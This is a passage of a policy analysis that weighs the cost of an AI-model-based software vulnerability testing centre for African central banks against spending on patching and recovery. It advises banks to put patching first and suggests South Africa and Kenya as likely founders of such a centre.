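The estimate could be too low. OpenBSD's code is public, and testing a product whose maker will not share its code would probably take more runs and find less. Heavier use would also cost far more. The centre's runs would consume about 9.6 billion tokens per model, whereas NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month with OpenAI. That many tokens would cost $7.5 million at Mythos Preview's input price alone, although OpenAI's prices differ. A developer might, however, provide free credits, as Anthropic did for Glasswing members.

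Some supervisors would reasonably prefer to spend the money on patching. At the centre's salaries, $200,000 would pay for nearly three specialists to help small lenders install updates and test their backups. The centre cannot replace this work. In the example, its warning was useful only because five banks could block connections within two days and install a patch within ten days. If Zambian lenders needed two months for each patch, the centre would mostly add to the list of flaws they had no time to fix.

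A central bank that has to choose should put patching and recovery first, along with early warning, which costs little more than a few salaries. Joining a testing centre makes more sense where banks already patch quickly and depend on regional software that nobody else tests. South Africa and Kenya are closer to that position than most, and they could start a centre without waiting for 52 other governments to agree.
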